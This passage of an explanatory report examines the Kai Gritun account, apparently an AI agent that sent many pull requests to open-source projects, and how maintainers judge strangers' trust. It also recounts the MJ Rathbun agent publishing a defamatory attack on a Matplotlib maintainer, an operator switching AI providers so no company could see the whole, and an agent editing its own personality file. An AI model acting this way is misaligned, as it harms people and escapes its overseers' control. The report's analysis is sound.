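# Kai Gritun, the AI agent that built a reputation across open-source projects

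## How does a stranger's code get into an open-source project?

Kai Gritun is a GitHub account that sent code changes to dozens of open-source projects in February 2026. Its user claimed in an email to be an autonomous AI agent. The security firm Socket compared the account's conduct to the XZ Utils attack, in which someone spent years earning trust on a small project and then hid a backdoor in its code. Both cases depend on how the people who run open-source projects decide which outsiders to trust.

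Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read, copy and change. Much of it is hosted on GitHub, a website where each project has a repository, which holds the code and the history of every change to it. One or more maintainers, often volunteers, decide which changes to accept. They regularly deal with strangers. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier count by Pinto and colleagues in which casual contributors made up 49% of all contributors to popular GitHub projects but wrote under 2% of the commits (recorded changes to code).

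### One small fix, from fork to release

A library is a package of ready-made code that other programs use. If a library that handles dates crashes on 29 February, a programmer with no connection to the project might find the faulty line and want to repair it, but she cannot edit the project's repository. According to *Anomalicious* (2021), usually only a core group can change the main repository directly, and everyone else's work goes through review.

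So she makes a fork, a personal copy of the repository. GitHub's documentation page *Pull requests* explains that anyone who can read a repository may fork it if the owner allows forks, and can then change the copy without further permission. She corrects the line, adds a test that gives the library a leap day as input, and records both changes in a commit. The original project is still unchanged, and its maintainers may not know about her.

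Then she opens a pull request, a proposal to bring her commit into the project. GitHub gives the proposal a page that shows her description, any discussion, the commits, the results of automated checks, and a comparison of the old and new code. Many projects run those checks through continuous integration, a system that builds the software with the proposed change and runs the project's tests on it. Maintainers may quickly reject a request that fails. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026), which examines requests that maintainers took for low-quality AI output, lists code that would not build as one of the reasons for rejecting a request without a full review. Code that passes can still have faults, because tests catch only those that somebody thought to test for.

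A maintainer now reads the change, and how closely they read it depends a good deal on what it touches. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 people with code-review experience whether they would accept a human-written change that had passed its tests, without asking for more explanation. For a low-risk cleanup, 86% said this was likely or very likely, compared with 8% for security-sensitive code, such as code that handles logins. The leap-day fix is near the low-risk end of that range.

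The maintainer may ask for revisions, refuse the pull request, leave it unanswered, or merge it into the project's code. Outsiders got their code merged reasonably often, at least before AI coding tools became common. *Building Digital Societies as Ecosystems* (Gomez Tejeiro, Chataing and colleagues, 2026) covers 464 open-source security projects up to May 2022, grouped into clusters that shared contributors. Projects accepted 61% of pull requests from people who mainly worked in another cluster, compared with 82% from people in their own. The typical accepted request from outside the cluster took 38 hours, about twice as long as one from inside.

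After the fix is merged, a maintainer has to publish a release before the library's users can get it through a normal update. A release is a numbered version, usually uploaded to a registry such as npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. Other projects list the library among their dependencies, the components they need to run. When they next update, which many do automatically, they receive the fix, and it later reaches the software that depends on them. Most of the people who receive the change never read it. They also use shortcuts to decide what to trust. *Trusting code in the wild* (2024), which covers packages for the programming language Rust, cites research in which developers treated contributors' reputation as a signal when choosing dependencies. A harmful change can spread the same way. When someone harms the users of software by tampering with a component or tool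 it depends on, security specialists call it a supply-chain attack.

### What each level of trust permits

After the merge, the programmer has one commit in the project's history and the same permissions as before, so her next pull request also goes to review. GitHub will show her as a contributor to the project, which outsiders can easily mistake for a position. Her code now runs wherever the library runs. If the reviewer missed a single malicious change, it could do damage without her gaining any more permissions.

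A contributor gains no formal power even after ten or fifty merged changes. But that record may lead a maintainer to review their next request with less suspicion, or to invite them to help run the project. There is no general rule for when to invite someone; each project's maintainers decide.

Commit access is the right to change a project's code directly. GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* sets out five roles with different permissions. The lowest, Read, covers roughly what any stranger can do in a public repository: fork it, report problems, comment and send pull requests. A person with this role can also submit a review, but cannot give the approval that some projects require before a merge. The next role, Triage, lets someone label and close other people's requests without changing the code. The third, Write, lets a person push commits to the repository and merge pull requests,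 including those of strangers. It also covers the automated workflows and the stored passwords and keys they use. A project can still limit what this person can change by protecting its main branch, the line of code from which it makes releases, and requiring someone else's approval there. Administrators can override that requirement, and they also decide who gets access.

The right to publish releases is separate from the right to change code, although anyone with the Write role or higher can also create releases and publish packages on GitHub. Outside registries such as npm keep their own lists of who may publish, so a project can let someone change its code without letting them ship it to users. A publisher has more power in one respect, because users install what the publisher uploads, and an uploaded package need not match the code that everyone can inspect in the repository.

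### What a maintainer can see about a stranger

The leap-day programmer's name links to her GitHub profile, which shows when she joined, a grid of coloured squares for her activity on each day of the past year, her public repositories, her followers, and some of her work in other projects. In the survey behind *Understanding Skills for OSS Communities on GitHub* (2022), 59% of maintainers had used GitHub to judge a possible contributor's skills, mainly from public activity. *A Preliminary Analysis on the Effects of Propensity to Trust* (2017) also describes how maintainers guess at the quality of a contribution partly from the author's earlier accepted work and from followers and stars (a star is a user's public bookmark of a repository).

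GitHub also awards a "Pull Shark" badge to people who have had pull requests merged. *A Lot of Talk and a Badge* (2023) reports that some maintainers saw it as a sign of an active contributor. But it was a poor guide to activity, since developers who had the badge wrote only negligibly more commits than those who did not.

The other evidence comes from the pull request, which shows whether the contributor answers questions, whether her answers fit the code, and whether she fixes test failures or disappears after the first comment.

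Most of these signals used to take time to produce. An old account had to be opened years in advance. For each merged pull request, somebody had to find a fault, read unfamiliar code, write the repair and deal with a reviewer. Rahman and colleagues interpret their survey using signalling theory, which treats such things as observable hints of a quality that nobody can observe directly. A hint is useful if people without the quality find it hard to fake. The activity grid was never very hard to fake, because Git, the program that records the commits, lets an author put any date on them.

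Gomez Tejeiro and colleagues found that having contributed to many different communities made no measurable difference to whether an outsider's pull request was merged, once they counted only work done before the request. People with a history in the particular project did have better odds. Those who already had write access had 2.3 times the odds of a merge, after the researchers adjusted for experience and the size of the change, and people with earlier pull requests to the same project also had better odds. These are correlations from security projects in the years before AI assistants.

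Rahman and colleagues asked reviewers what influences them when a newcomer sends a change that AI largely wrote. Only 23% rated an active GitHub profile as highly or extremely influential, compared with 82% for a professional response to first feedback and 81% for evidence of testing. Reviewers may describe themselves as more careful than they are, so the gap in practice could be smaller. Still, the researchers' explanation is plausible. They argue that generative AI has made several of the old signs of effort easy to produce. A fluent description, for instance, no longer shows that the person who sent it understood the change. Replying well to a reviewer is harder without understanding, they argue, at least for a person who only passes on what a model wrote.

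### AI agents and OpenClaw

A language model on its own produces text. An AI agent is a language model given tools and a goal, which takes many steps without a person approving each one. Software sends the model the goal and a list of tools it may call, such as one that runs a command on the computer. The model outputs a tool's name and input, and the software runs the tool and returns the result. The model then chooses its next step, and the loop continues until the model signals that it has finished or something stops it. The person or organisation that sets up and runs the agent is its operator.

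OpenClaw is a free, open-source platform for running such agents. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* explains that the platform has no language model of its own, but connects an existing one, such as Anthropic's Claude, to the operator's files and programs. The operator gives instructions through a chat app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. When the magazine's writer asked for a transcript of some voice memos, the agent downloaded transcription software from GitHub, installed it, and saved the transcripts on the desktop. Many users kept their agents running day and night on a small computer bought for the purpose. An agent can also start work without a message, since United Nations University's *the lobster in the machine* describes OpenClaw as a background program that wakes at intervals to check for work.

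OpenClaw's website advertises an assistant that sends email, browses the web, fills in forms, reads and writes files and runs commands. Its documentation also describes scheduled tasks and the use of several agents at once. The operator decides how much of this an agent may do, and can withhold particular tools or confine the agent to a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer.

A computer can carry out by command every step that the programmer took in the leap-day repair, from the fork to the pull request. OpenClaw also has skills, which are files of written instructions that load into the model's prompt. One, reproduced in Open Skill Index's *GitHub Skill*, tells the agent how to open and merge pull requests, comment on reported problems and check test results. Another, according to Playbooks' *gh-issues skill*, collects the problems that users have reported in a repository, starts several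 sub-agents in parallel to write fixes, opens the pull requests, and then watches for reviewers' comments and addresses them. The agent can therefore carry on even the exchange with the reviewer, the signal that Rahman's respondents valued most, without a person's help. It still has only the permissions of the GitHub account it uses, so with a new account it has the same access as any other stranger.

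The platform was very new when Kai Gritun appeared. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, began it as a weekend project, and the first commit dates from 25 November 2025. By January 2026 it was called Clawdbot. Anthropic objected that this sounded too much like Claude, so Steinberger renamed it Moltbot and, a few days later, OpenClaw. It had about 116,000 stars on GitHub around the end of January. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) reported that by 15 February it had 196,000 stars and 10,000 commits from 600 contributors. Steinberger announced that weekend that he was joining OpenAI and would hand the project to an independent foundation. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* reported about 388,000 stars and more than 80,000 commits by 26 August, and called OpenClaw the fastest-growing project in the site's history.

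Its maintainers soon faced an unusually large number of pull requests from strangers. Some contributors had several hundred each, and the maintainer Josh Lehman described them as running "automated software factories that were just mining everything for issues." The project's badges showed how many of a person's pull requests it had merged, and the maintainers took a high number as a reason to trust that person. People began to copy other contributors' pull requests and submit them as their own. Vincent Koc, another maintainer, said they were trying to build credibility by collecting merges.

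## What did the Kai Gritun account do?

Someone registered the GitHub account kaigritun on 1 February 2026. Within two weeks it had opened 103 pull requests in 95 repositories, and several projects had merged its code. These figures, and most of what others have written about the account, come from Sarah Gooding's *AI Agent Lands PRs in Major OSS Projects* (2026), a post on Socket's blog. But the full record of one pull request is public, and records from two other projects help to check parts of Gooding's report.

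### The first two weeks of February

The account was active from its second day. Gooding dates its forks of popular repositories to between 2 and 12 February. Forking is the normal first step towards a pull request, so anyone who sends requests to 95 repositories will end up with about 95 forks. But Lore Apostol's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection*, on the technology site TechNadu, describes "mass-forking" as a way to build a credible history quickly. A fork does put a famous project's name among the repositories on the forker's profile, which might impress a visitor who doesn't look closely.

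For one request, to a project called ESLint Plugin Unicorn, the account sent a revised change on 8 February, and the project's owner merged it on 10 February.

At about that time, "Kai Gritun" emailed Nolan Lawson, who maintains PouchDB, a database written in JavaScript, and offered to help. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026), published on Monday 16 February, says the email arrived "last week", which means 9 February at the earliest. Lawson is also an engineer at Socket, a company that sells protection against supply-chain attacks.

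Socket published its post between 12 and 14 February. The post covers forks made on 12 February, so it can hardly be older than that. It also places in the same week a quarrel that Willison (2026) noted on 12 February, in which an AI agent published an attack on a maintainer of the charting library Matplotlib who had closed its pull request. A GitHub user linked to the post in the ESLint Plugin Unicorn request on 14 February, so it can't be newer than that. The account was then at most 13 days old, so Socket rounded up slightly when it wrote "2 weeks" in its announcement on the social network Mastodon.

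The trade publication CSO Online published its article at 19:21 UTC on 16 February, 15 days after the account started with a blank profile.

### The change to ESLint Plugin Unicorn

ESLint checks JavaScript code for likely mistakes, and ESLint Plugin Unicorn adds more rules to it. One of these rules, prefer-spread, finds code that copies a list with the older `list.slice()` and suggests the newer `[...list]`. The two give the same result for an ordinary list.

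The suggestion is wrong for some other kinds of data. A typed array is a list that holds only numbers of one fixed format, such as single bytes. Copying it with `slice` gives another typed array, but the newer form turns it into an ordinary list of numbers, so following the advice could silently break code that expects bytes. An ArrayBuffer, a raw block of memory, cannot be copied with the newer form, so there the mistake at least produces an error. Someone had already reported the problem to the project.

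The account's pull request, *fix(prefer-spread): skip TypedArray and ArrayBuffer constructor calls* (2026), stopped the rule from flagging code that creates a TypedArray or ArrayBuffer and copies it in the same expression. Its tidy description covered the problem, the solution, the limitations and the tests, and did not mention AI. The project's existing tests had listed one such expression as code the rule should flag. The account moved it to the list of acceptable code and added tests for the other types.

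Sindre Sorhus, the project's owner, found two faults. The account had wrongly included Blob and File, two types that hold file-like data, in its list of typed arrays. It had also written its own list when the project already had one in a shared file. A newcomer could easily make either mistake, and the second is typical of someone who has read little beyond the code that needs fixing. The account removed the two types, switched to the shared list, thanked Sorhus for the review and explained what it had changed. Sorhus merged the request after 18 automated checks had passed.

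This was a competent exchange, of the kind that reviewers in Rahman and colleagues' survey said would influence them most. The fix is narrower than it looks. The account explained the problem with an example from the original report, in which a program copies a typed array named `u8` with `u8.slice(0)`. The merged change does not cover that example. It recognises a typed array only where the array is created, because ESLint's rules cannot determine what type of data a variable holds. The account said this openly and pointed to an existing workaround, in which programmers give their variables names such as `arrayBuffer` so that the rule ignores them. Programmers rarely create an array and copy it in the same expression, so the change probably spared few people a false warning. It was still correct, and Sorhus could see its limits when he accepted it.

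On 14 February a user called Qix- wrote under the merged request that its author was an AI agent, linked to Socket's post and added, "Feels very XZ-utils vibes." The thread has no reply from Sorhus and no sign that he reversed the merge.

### Nx, Clack and Cloudflare

Gooding's other example of a major project that merged the account's code is Nx, a tool for building and testing large collections of code. It is less clear whether Clack and Cloudflare merged the account's code, because CSO Online lists them with Nx and ESLint Plugin Unicorn as having successful commits "or commits being considered", without specifying which had been accepted.

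Clack is a library for building text prompts in command-line programs. It draws a line down the left side of the prompts, and version 1.0.0 added an option, `withGuide`, to turn the line off. The option had no effect on some types of prompt. Socket described the account's change as a fix for this, and Clack's changelog has a matching entry under version 1.0.1: "Fixes `withGuide` support in password and path prompts." The entry doesn't include the author's name. Six other entries for that version concern `withGuide`, and one of them adds support for it to the password prompt, so several people may have been working on the problem at once. The account's change was probably merged, but the entry could describe somebody else's work. If it was the account's, everyone who installed version 1.0.1 received the code, and no later entry up to version 1.5.1 records its removal.

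The Cloudflare change was to workers-sdk, a set of tools for programmers who run their software on the company's servers. The fault was most likely one that a user had reported in October 2025. One of the tools, Wrangler, can list a customer's Vectorize indexes, which are a type of database, and its `--json` option should print the list in a format that other programs can read. But Wrangler printed the line "Listing Vectorize indexes..." first, so a program that tried to read the output as JSON would fail.

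A public analysis of that report, *wrangler vectorize list --json outputs invalid json*, found that the bug was still present in version 4.60.0 and rated the fix "easy". Cloudflare had fixed the same bug in a related command in September 2025 by printing the line only when the user had not asked for JSON. Two other commands needed the same condition. The analysis gave the files, line numbers and corrected code for both, which left little for a person or an agent to work out. There is no evidence that the account used the analysis, and no public evidence that Cloudflare merged the account's change.

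The three faults whose details are known were all small, with fairly obvious fixes that required little understanding of the surrounding project. Users had reported at least two of them weeks or months before, but nobody had fixed them. Such jobs suit an AI agent as well as they suit a newcomer who wants to help. Socket found nothing malicious in the account's code, and CSO Online quotes its verdict that "from a purely technical standpoint, open source got improvements."

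### How many of the pull requests were merged?

The account opened 103 pull requests in 95 repositories and hardly ever came back to a project with a second piece of work. Because there were only eight more requests than repositories, at least 87 repositories received exactly one. Over a full fortnight, 103 requests would be about seven a day, but Socket must have counted them by 14 February at the latest, so the true rate was nearer eight or nine.

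The number of accepted pull requests is less clear. Gooding also reports 23 commits in 22 repositories, but says these included forks and smaller repositories. CSO Online turned this into "23 commits across 22 of those projects", meaning the projects that had received pull requests. That wording implies that 22 of them accepted the account's code, which Gooding's figures do not show.

People can commit to their own repositories, including forks, without asking anyone. GitHub shows a monthly summary on each user's profile, with the number of commits and the number of repositories they went to. Socket's figures have the same form and probably come from there. GitHub generally counts a commit only if it carries an email address linked to the user's account and is on the repository's default branch. People normally prepare a pull request on a side branch, as the account did for ESLint Plugin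 Unicorn, and those commits do not count until they reach the default branch.

This explains why an account with 103 pull requests, each containing at least one commit, could be credited with only 23 commits. If the figures do come from the profile, probably no more than 22 projects had merged something by then, because a merged request would usually have added at least one commit to the total. The number was lower if some of the 22 were forks or the account's own repositories. The limit isn't strict, because a maintainer may, for example, copy a contributor's change into a commit of their own, which the contributor's profile does not show.

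Even at the upper limit, fewer than a quarter of the 95 repositories had accepted anything from the account. By comparison, the security projects that Gomez Tejeiro and colleagues examined accepted 61% of outsiders' requests. The comparison is unfair to the account in one respect, since many of its requests were only days old and maintainers may have accepted some of them later.

Far fewer than 22 merges are firmly documented. The ESLint Plugin Unicorn merge has direct public proof in the pull request. The Nx merge has good authority in Socket's report, and a changelog entry that fits makes the Clack merge probable. Gooding's post mentions "several", which is consistent with this.

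### The email to Nolan Lawson

The account did not identify itself as an AI on GitHub, but it did so at the start of its email to Lawson. It introduced itself as "an autonomous AI agent" and wrote, "I can actually write and ship code, not just chat". It said it had "6+ merged PRs [pull requests] on OpenClaw" and was looking for "high-impact projects". It asked whether Lawson would like it to work on open issues (reported problems) in PouchDB or other projects he maintained, and offered to "start small to prove quality".

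Apostol describes the account's emails as offers of paid consulting, but the passage CSO Online quotes does not mention money. It reads like a volunteer's letter, though a volunteer with a side business may hope that free work will lead to paid work, and Socket read the email that way. Socket and Apostol both mention emails to "maintainers", in the plural, but only the text of the one to Lawson is public.

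The claim about OpenClaw is difficult to confirm, but the project was taking in changes so fast that six merged pull requests would not have been remarkable. The account also sent eight more pull requests than there were repositories, so it could have sent six or more to OpenClaw and one to nearly every other repository.

Socket's count of commits fits the claim less well. If 23 commits went to 22 repositories, no repository received more than two, but six separate merges in OpenClaw's main repository would normally have left six commits there. The claim could be an exaggeration, or it could still be true if OpenClaw's maintainers applied the changes under their own names, if the account used an email address that GitHub did not link to it, or if the merges were spread over several of OpenClaw's repositories.

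In its release notes for version 2026.2.12, OpenClaw (2026) thanks more than forty contributors by username, and kaigritun is not among them. This is only weak evidence against the claim, because some entries name no contributor and a change merged in the first days of February would have gone into an earlier version.

It is also odd that the email leads with OpenClaw. Lawson works in JavaScript, where ESLint Plugin Unicorn and Nx are well known, and a merge in either would have been a stronger recommendation to him than six in a personal-assistant program less than three months old. Perhaps the writer sent the email before the merges in those two projects, or used the same text for every recipient. OpenClaw was also the product Kai Gritun had built its business around.

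### The website and its services

Kai Gritun had a professional-looking website and a social media presence. According to CSO Online, it advertised paid help with setting up, managing and maintaining OpenClaw. Customers could pay in cryptocurrency or by ordinary means. Apostol reports that neither the website nor the GitHub profile said that an AI was behind it. The sender claimed to be an AI in the email, but customers who saw only the website and maintainers who saw only a pull request would not have known this.

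There was a plausible market for this, because OpenClaw had become famous within weeks and installing it safely takes some technical skill. Others had seen the same opportunity. Willison quotes Kris Marszalek, the founder of AI.com, who had bought a Super Bowl commercial and was promoting his company as an "easy-to-use and secure implementation of OpenClaw" that needed no technical skills. Willison thought it looked like vaporware, a product that exists mainly in its advertising, because visitors to the site could only reserve a name. If the claim in the email was true, a consultant with code accepted into OpenClaw itself would, by comparison, have had real work to show.

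Whether anyone bought the services is unknown, and so is the identity of whoever would have received the money.

### How the press told the story

In a subheading on its website, Socket described the agent as "merging PRs into major OSS projects" (OSS stands for open-source software). This was less accurate than Socket's figures, because the account could only propose changes to those projects, and their maintainers did the merging.

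CSO Online took its article from its sister publication InfoWorld, so the two versions count as one report. Besides the error about the 22 projects, the article gets a second number wrong when it refers to "the 103 projects receiving PRs". There were 103 pull requests and 95 repositories. The article adds to Socket's post a comment from an outside specialist, Eugene Neelou of the security company Wallarm, who said that "software contribution itself is becoming programmable".

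Apostol's article departs further from its source. It presents OpenClaw as the agent's consulting brand, but OpenClaw is Peter Steinberger's platform, and Kai Gritun only offered help with it. An opening bullet point mentions "cryptocurrency-related services", though the text below it correctly says that the agent accepted payment in cryptocurrency. The article also states as fact that maintainers did not know they were dealing with an AI. Socket had written on Mastodon that they "don't seem to know", which is as much as the evidence supports. Nobody in the ESLint Plugin Unicorn thread mentions AI until four days after the merge, but Sorhus may have suspected it and judged the code on its merits.

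The boldest claim in Apostol's article is that the agent both wrote the code and looked for customers "without human intervention". An email in which the sender calls itself autonomous is weak evidence for that, since a person could have written it.

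## Who ran the account, and how much did the AI do on its own?

Nobody has publicly claimed the Kai Gritun account. CSO Online's article contains no comment from Kai Gritun or an operator, and no later reply to Socket's post has surfaced. There is also no public report of what happened to the account. Outsiders can only infer how the account worked from the traces it left.

Several arrangements could have produced much the same pull requests. Someone may have given an agent a broad goal, such as earning money, and left it to choose the projects, write to the maintainers and perhaps think up the consulting business. Someone may have planned the business and used an agent to build its reputation. Or a person may have chosen the projects and submitted the pull requests, used a language model to write the code and messages, and called this an autonomous agent because it sounded impressive.

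### The email, the computer and the money

The sender's claim to be an AI deserves some weight, because it could easily have put a maintainer off, and a freelancer who only wanted work would have had little reason to make it. But Kai Gritun sold help with OpenClaw, and an agent that seemed to find its own clients would be good advertising for that service. If a language model did write the claim, it may also have had no reliable information about how closely its operator was steering it.

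According to Socket's report, as relayed by Apostol, the email apparently came through Gmail and passed two standard checks, SPF and DKIM. SPF checks that the domain's owner allows the sending server to send its mail. DKIM checks a digital signature that the sending domain adds to the message. Together they rule out a simple forgery, in which someone puts a Gmail address on a message from their own server. They confirm that Google handled the message, but not whether a person or a program wrote it.

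The checks also cannot link the mailbox to the GitHub account, since anyone could have opened a Gmail address in Kai Gritun's name. An impostor is unlikely, though, because the email was sent before Socket's post, when hardly anyone had heard of the account and there was little to gain from using its name.

An email's headers record technical details such as the route it took, and one of them gave the sending computer's name as "Mac-mini". Messages written on Gmail's website do not normally carry the name of the user's computer, so this one probably came from a mail program or a script. Many OpenClaw users bought a Mac mini, a small Apple desktop, for their agents, and Socket considered the name consistent with that. But the Mac mini is also an ordinary home and office computer, and its owner can change the name it reports.

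The location given for Kai Gritun, New York, does even less to identify who ran the account. Anyone can enter any city in an online profile. A location worked out from an internet address is harder to fake, but people can route a connection through a machine in another city.

The website's payment options are more informative. Software can create a cryptocurrency wallet without anyone checking who owns it, but card payments and bank transfers normally go to an account whose holder has shown identification to a bank or payment company. If the card and bank options worked, a person or a registered company stood to receive the money. This makes it very unlikely that the agent was working purely for itself, though it doesn't show who chose the 95 repositories.

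People who discussed Socket's post online had similar doubts. The free-software developer cwebber found it alarming that the agent was asking for money, and worried about agents that fund themselves. A user called aeva compared the scheme to a scam in which someone starts washing a stranger's car windscreen and then demands payment to finish. aeva thought the agent was more likely "funding a human to not work". cwebber agreed that this was almost certainly true for now, and called "autonomous agents" a misnomer because none of them are really autonomous yet. Someone in the thread also suspected that an AI wrote much of Socket's post. Nobody offered evidence for this, and it would not affect the parts that the public record of pull requests confirms.

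### MJ Rathbun and the Matplotlib maintainer

There is much more evidence about the agent behind that week's quarrel over Matplotlib, the main library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Matplotlib has about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers, described the quarrel in four blog posts, starting with *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

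Shambaugh had found a way to make a small part of Matplotlib faster and wrote it up as a "good first issue", a task that maintainers set aside for newcomers. He says he spent longer describing and measuring the improvement than it would have taken to program it, because the point was to let someone learn. A GitHub account called crabby-rathbun, which used the name MJ Rathbun and identified itself as an OpenClaw agent, submitted a pull request for the task. Shambaugh closed it. The task was reserved for learners, and Matplotlib also required a human to be involved in any new code and to show that they understood it.

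The agent replied in the thread with a link to a post on its own blog, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", dated 11 February. The post, about 1,100 words long, accused Shambaugh of prejudice and attributed his decision to insecurity, claiming that he felt threatened by an AI able to do his work and "tried to protect his little fiefdom". It used his record of contributions to portray him as a hypocrite, drew on personal information from elsewhere on the web, and presented invented details as fact. A second post listed lessons from the affair, including "Research is weaponizable". The agent later published an apology, but the attack stayed online and the account kept sending code to other projects.

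Matplotlib's maintainers eventually decided that the speed gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines, so they would not have merged the change anyway. Even so, about a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online about the attack sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked directly to its blog. The technology site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up, and had to withdraw the article.

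The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. In the statement that Shambaugh quotes, they described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could help scientific software projects. The agent's job was to find and fix bugs in such projects and open pull requests. It ran on OpenClaw in a sandboxed virtual machine (a simulated computer) and had its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several companies so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing.

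The operator had told the agent to set up scheduled tasks for nearly everything: looking for repositories, making forks, writing fixes, opening pull requests, checking for mentions and replying to comments. They had also told it to blog often so they could read about its work without receiving messages. Most of their messages to it were five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on a pull request, they usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the agent passed on the angry reactions, the operator told it only to act more professionally. They did not explain why they kept it running for six more days. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* quotes their conditional apology to Shambaugh: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

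The operator also published the agent's "soul" document, a text file that sets the personality of an OpenClaw agent. It began by telling the agent that it was important and "a scientific programming God!" Other lines told it to have strong opinions, to push back against humans or AIs who tried to intimidate it, and to champion free speech. The "only real rule" was not to be an asshole or leak private information, and everything else was "fair game". None of these lines told the agent to attack anyone, and there was no sign of jailbreaking, the use of specially written prompts to get around a model's safety training. The agent could also edit the file, and the operator did not know when the lines about standing firm and free speech had been added or changed.

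### Did someone order the attack?

Shambaugh plotted the account's GitHub activity and found that it had acted at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours straight, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack came eight hours into that stretch. A person working alone by hand would have had to sleep, so software was almost certainly operating the account. But the chart would look the same if the operator had sent the agent instructions during those hours.

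Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without anyone directing or approving the attack, a 20% chance that the operator ordered it or expected it and let it happen, and a 5% chance that there was no agent and a person wrote the post or prompted a chatbot to write it. He thought the operator had probably written some of the soul document and the agent had added to it.

Shambaugh had a good deal of evidence that an AI wrote the text. The research and two posts of about 1,000 words each had appeared faster than a person could have produced them, and they had the stylistic habits of a language model. The operator's own statement, by contrast, had spelling mistakes and a more wandering argument. There is less evidence about whose idea the attack was. Shambaugh pointed out that the soul document in the operator's statement matched the one the agent had posted, apart from a few missing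 lines at the end. This is weak evidence, because the operator could publish on the agent's blog and could have arranged both. His better argument is that a troll would hardly have let the agent apologise and then stop attacking people.

On the other side, Shambaugh noted that the operator was anonymous, had waited six days to give an account, and might have invented all of it. Someone also created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within an hour or two of the story spreading on the forum Hacker News, so there was money to be made from the publicity, though Shambaugh suspected that unconnected opportunists were behind the coin.

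The agent's own account of events doesn't help much. In one comment it wrote that "MJ" had told it, only after the incident, to stop wasting effort on arguments with maintainers. But it gave MJ's username as crabby-rathbun, which was its own, so it had apparently confused itself with its operator. Kai Gritun's description of itself in the email could be wrong in the same way, even if an AI wrote it in good faith.

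Others were more doubtful. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might do this by itself, but it would also be trivial to prompt one to do it while staying in full control. Daniel Feenberg, commenting on the security specialist Bruce Schneier's post *Malicious AI* (2026), objected that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt. In a Hacker News discussion below a comment by japhyr, the user fl0ki observed that an operator has the keys to the same accounts as the agent, so nobody can conclusively prove which of them wrote a message. This applies to Kai Gritun too, since even a full log of the account's actions on GitHub would show only that someone or something with access had performed them.

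Shambaugh argued that whether a person or the AI started an attack changes little for the victims, because an operator who can order such attacks cheaply and anonymously is as worrying as an agent that starts them unprompted. A reader called ag disagreed, since people can pass off deliberate misconduct as an AI's innocent mistake if nobody asks who was responsible. Nobody was attacked in Kai Gritun's case, but ag's point still matters in deciding how far to trust the account, because a person with a plan may have intentions that don't show in the code.

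### The likeliest arrangement

If MJ Rathbun's operator told the truth, an agent needed only a short description of the job, some scheduled tasks and a few brief messages to find repositories, send fixes and answer reviewers. Kai Gritun could have worked the same way, but on popular JavaScript projects instead of scientific ones and with a consulting business attached.

Kai Gritun's pull requests fit that picture, because it rarely returned to a project. A person trying to build a reputation by hand would more naturally stay with a few projects, where each fix makes the next one easier and the maintainers get to know them. An agent that starts each task afresh loses much less by moving on. Still, a person with a good coding assistant could send eight or nine small fixes a day. Steady work through several nights would be strong evidence against a person at the keyboard, but no hour-by-hour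 chart of Kai Gritun's activity, like the one Shambaugh made, appears to be public.

People do pose as AI agents. Shambaugh cites an early Tsinghua University study that estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents. It was unclear how many of them wrote the posts by hand and how many told an agent what to post. The figure can't be applied to GitHub, because pretending was part of the fun on Moltbook, but it is a reason to take the possibility seriously.

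Most likely, an operator planned the business, or at least wanted the income, and left an agent to do most of the daily work. The agent probably chose many of the repositories, since going through 95 projects by hand would have defeated the purpose of having an agent. We can only guess whether it also decided to email Lawson, because there is much less evidence about Kai Gritun than Shambaugh had about the agent in his case. He had that agent's blog, its instructions, a record of its activity and a statement from its operator, and he still left a one-in-four chance that a person had directed or written the attack.

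### What GitHub's rules allow

GitHub's current terms of service took effect on 27 April 2026, about ten weeks after Socket's post, so they show how the company would treat such an account now. The terms allow only humans to create accounts and forbid registration by bots or other automated methods. A person may, however, set up a machine account used only for automated tasks. That person must accept the terms, provide a valid email address and take responsibility for what the machine does, even if other people also direct it. Each person may have one free machine account alongside one free personal account. Free accounts don't require a real name, and these account rules don't require the owner to label the profile as a machine's.

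An operator could therefore have opened the kaigritun account and handed it to an agent without breaking these rules, as long as they had no other free machine account. If the agent registered the account itself, that broke the rules. Agents are technically able to do so. One created its own GitHub account in July 2026 during a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute, according to the technical paper that Willison quotes. A person doing the work by hand would have had to use a free personal account, and would have broken the rules if they already had another. An operator who let an agent run a machine account but sometimes used it by hand would also have broken them.

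It is harder to say whether the account's conduct was acceptable. GitHub's acceptable use policies prohibit "automated excessive bulk activity" but set no numerical limit. Kai Gritun submitted many requests, but most projects received only one, and the requests whose details are known addressed real faults. The policies also forbid fake accounts and fraudulent misrepresentation of identity. Using a made-up name does not by itself break that rule, because real names are optional, and not disclosing that an AI wrote the code is different from claiming that a human did. GitHub would have a stronger case if the person behind the account had told maintainers that no AI was involved, but there is no evidence of this.

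The emails are the most likely violation. GitHub's policies bar users from taking information from the site for spamming, which they define to include sending unsolicited emails to other users. The email to Lawson was unsolicited. The rule would seem to apply if the sender found his address on GitHub and sent similar offers to other maintainers, as Socket's mention of several recipients suggests. It would not apply if the address came from Lawson's own website or from npm.

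## Was it reputation farming?

Socket accused Kai Gritun of reputation farming, which means producing activity mainly to make an account look trustworthy. The accusation did not depend on GitHub's rules or on any fault in the code. It is hard to prove because it depends on the main motive of an unknown operator.

### Earlier cases

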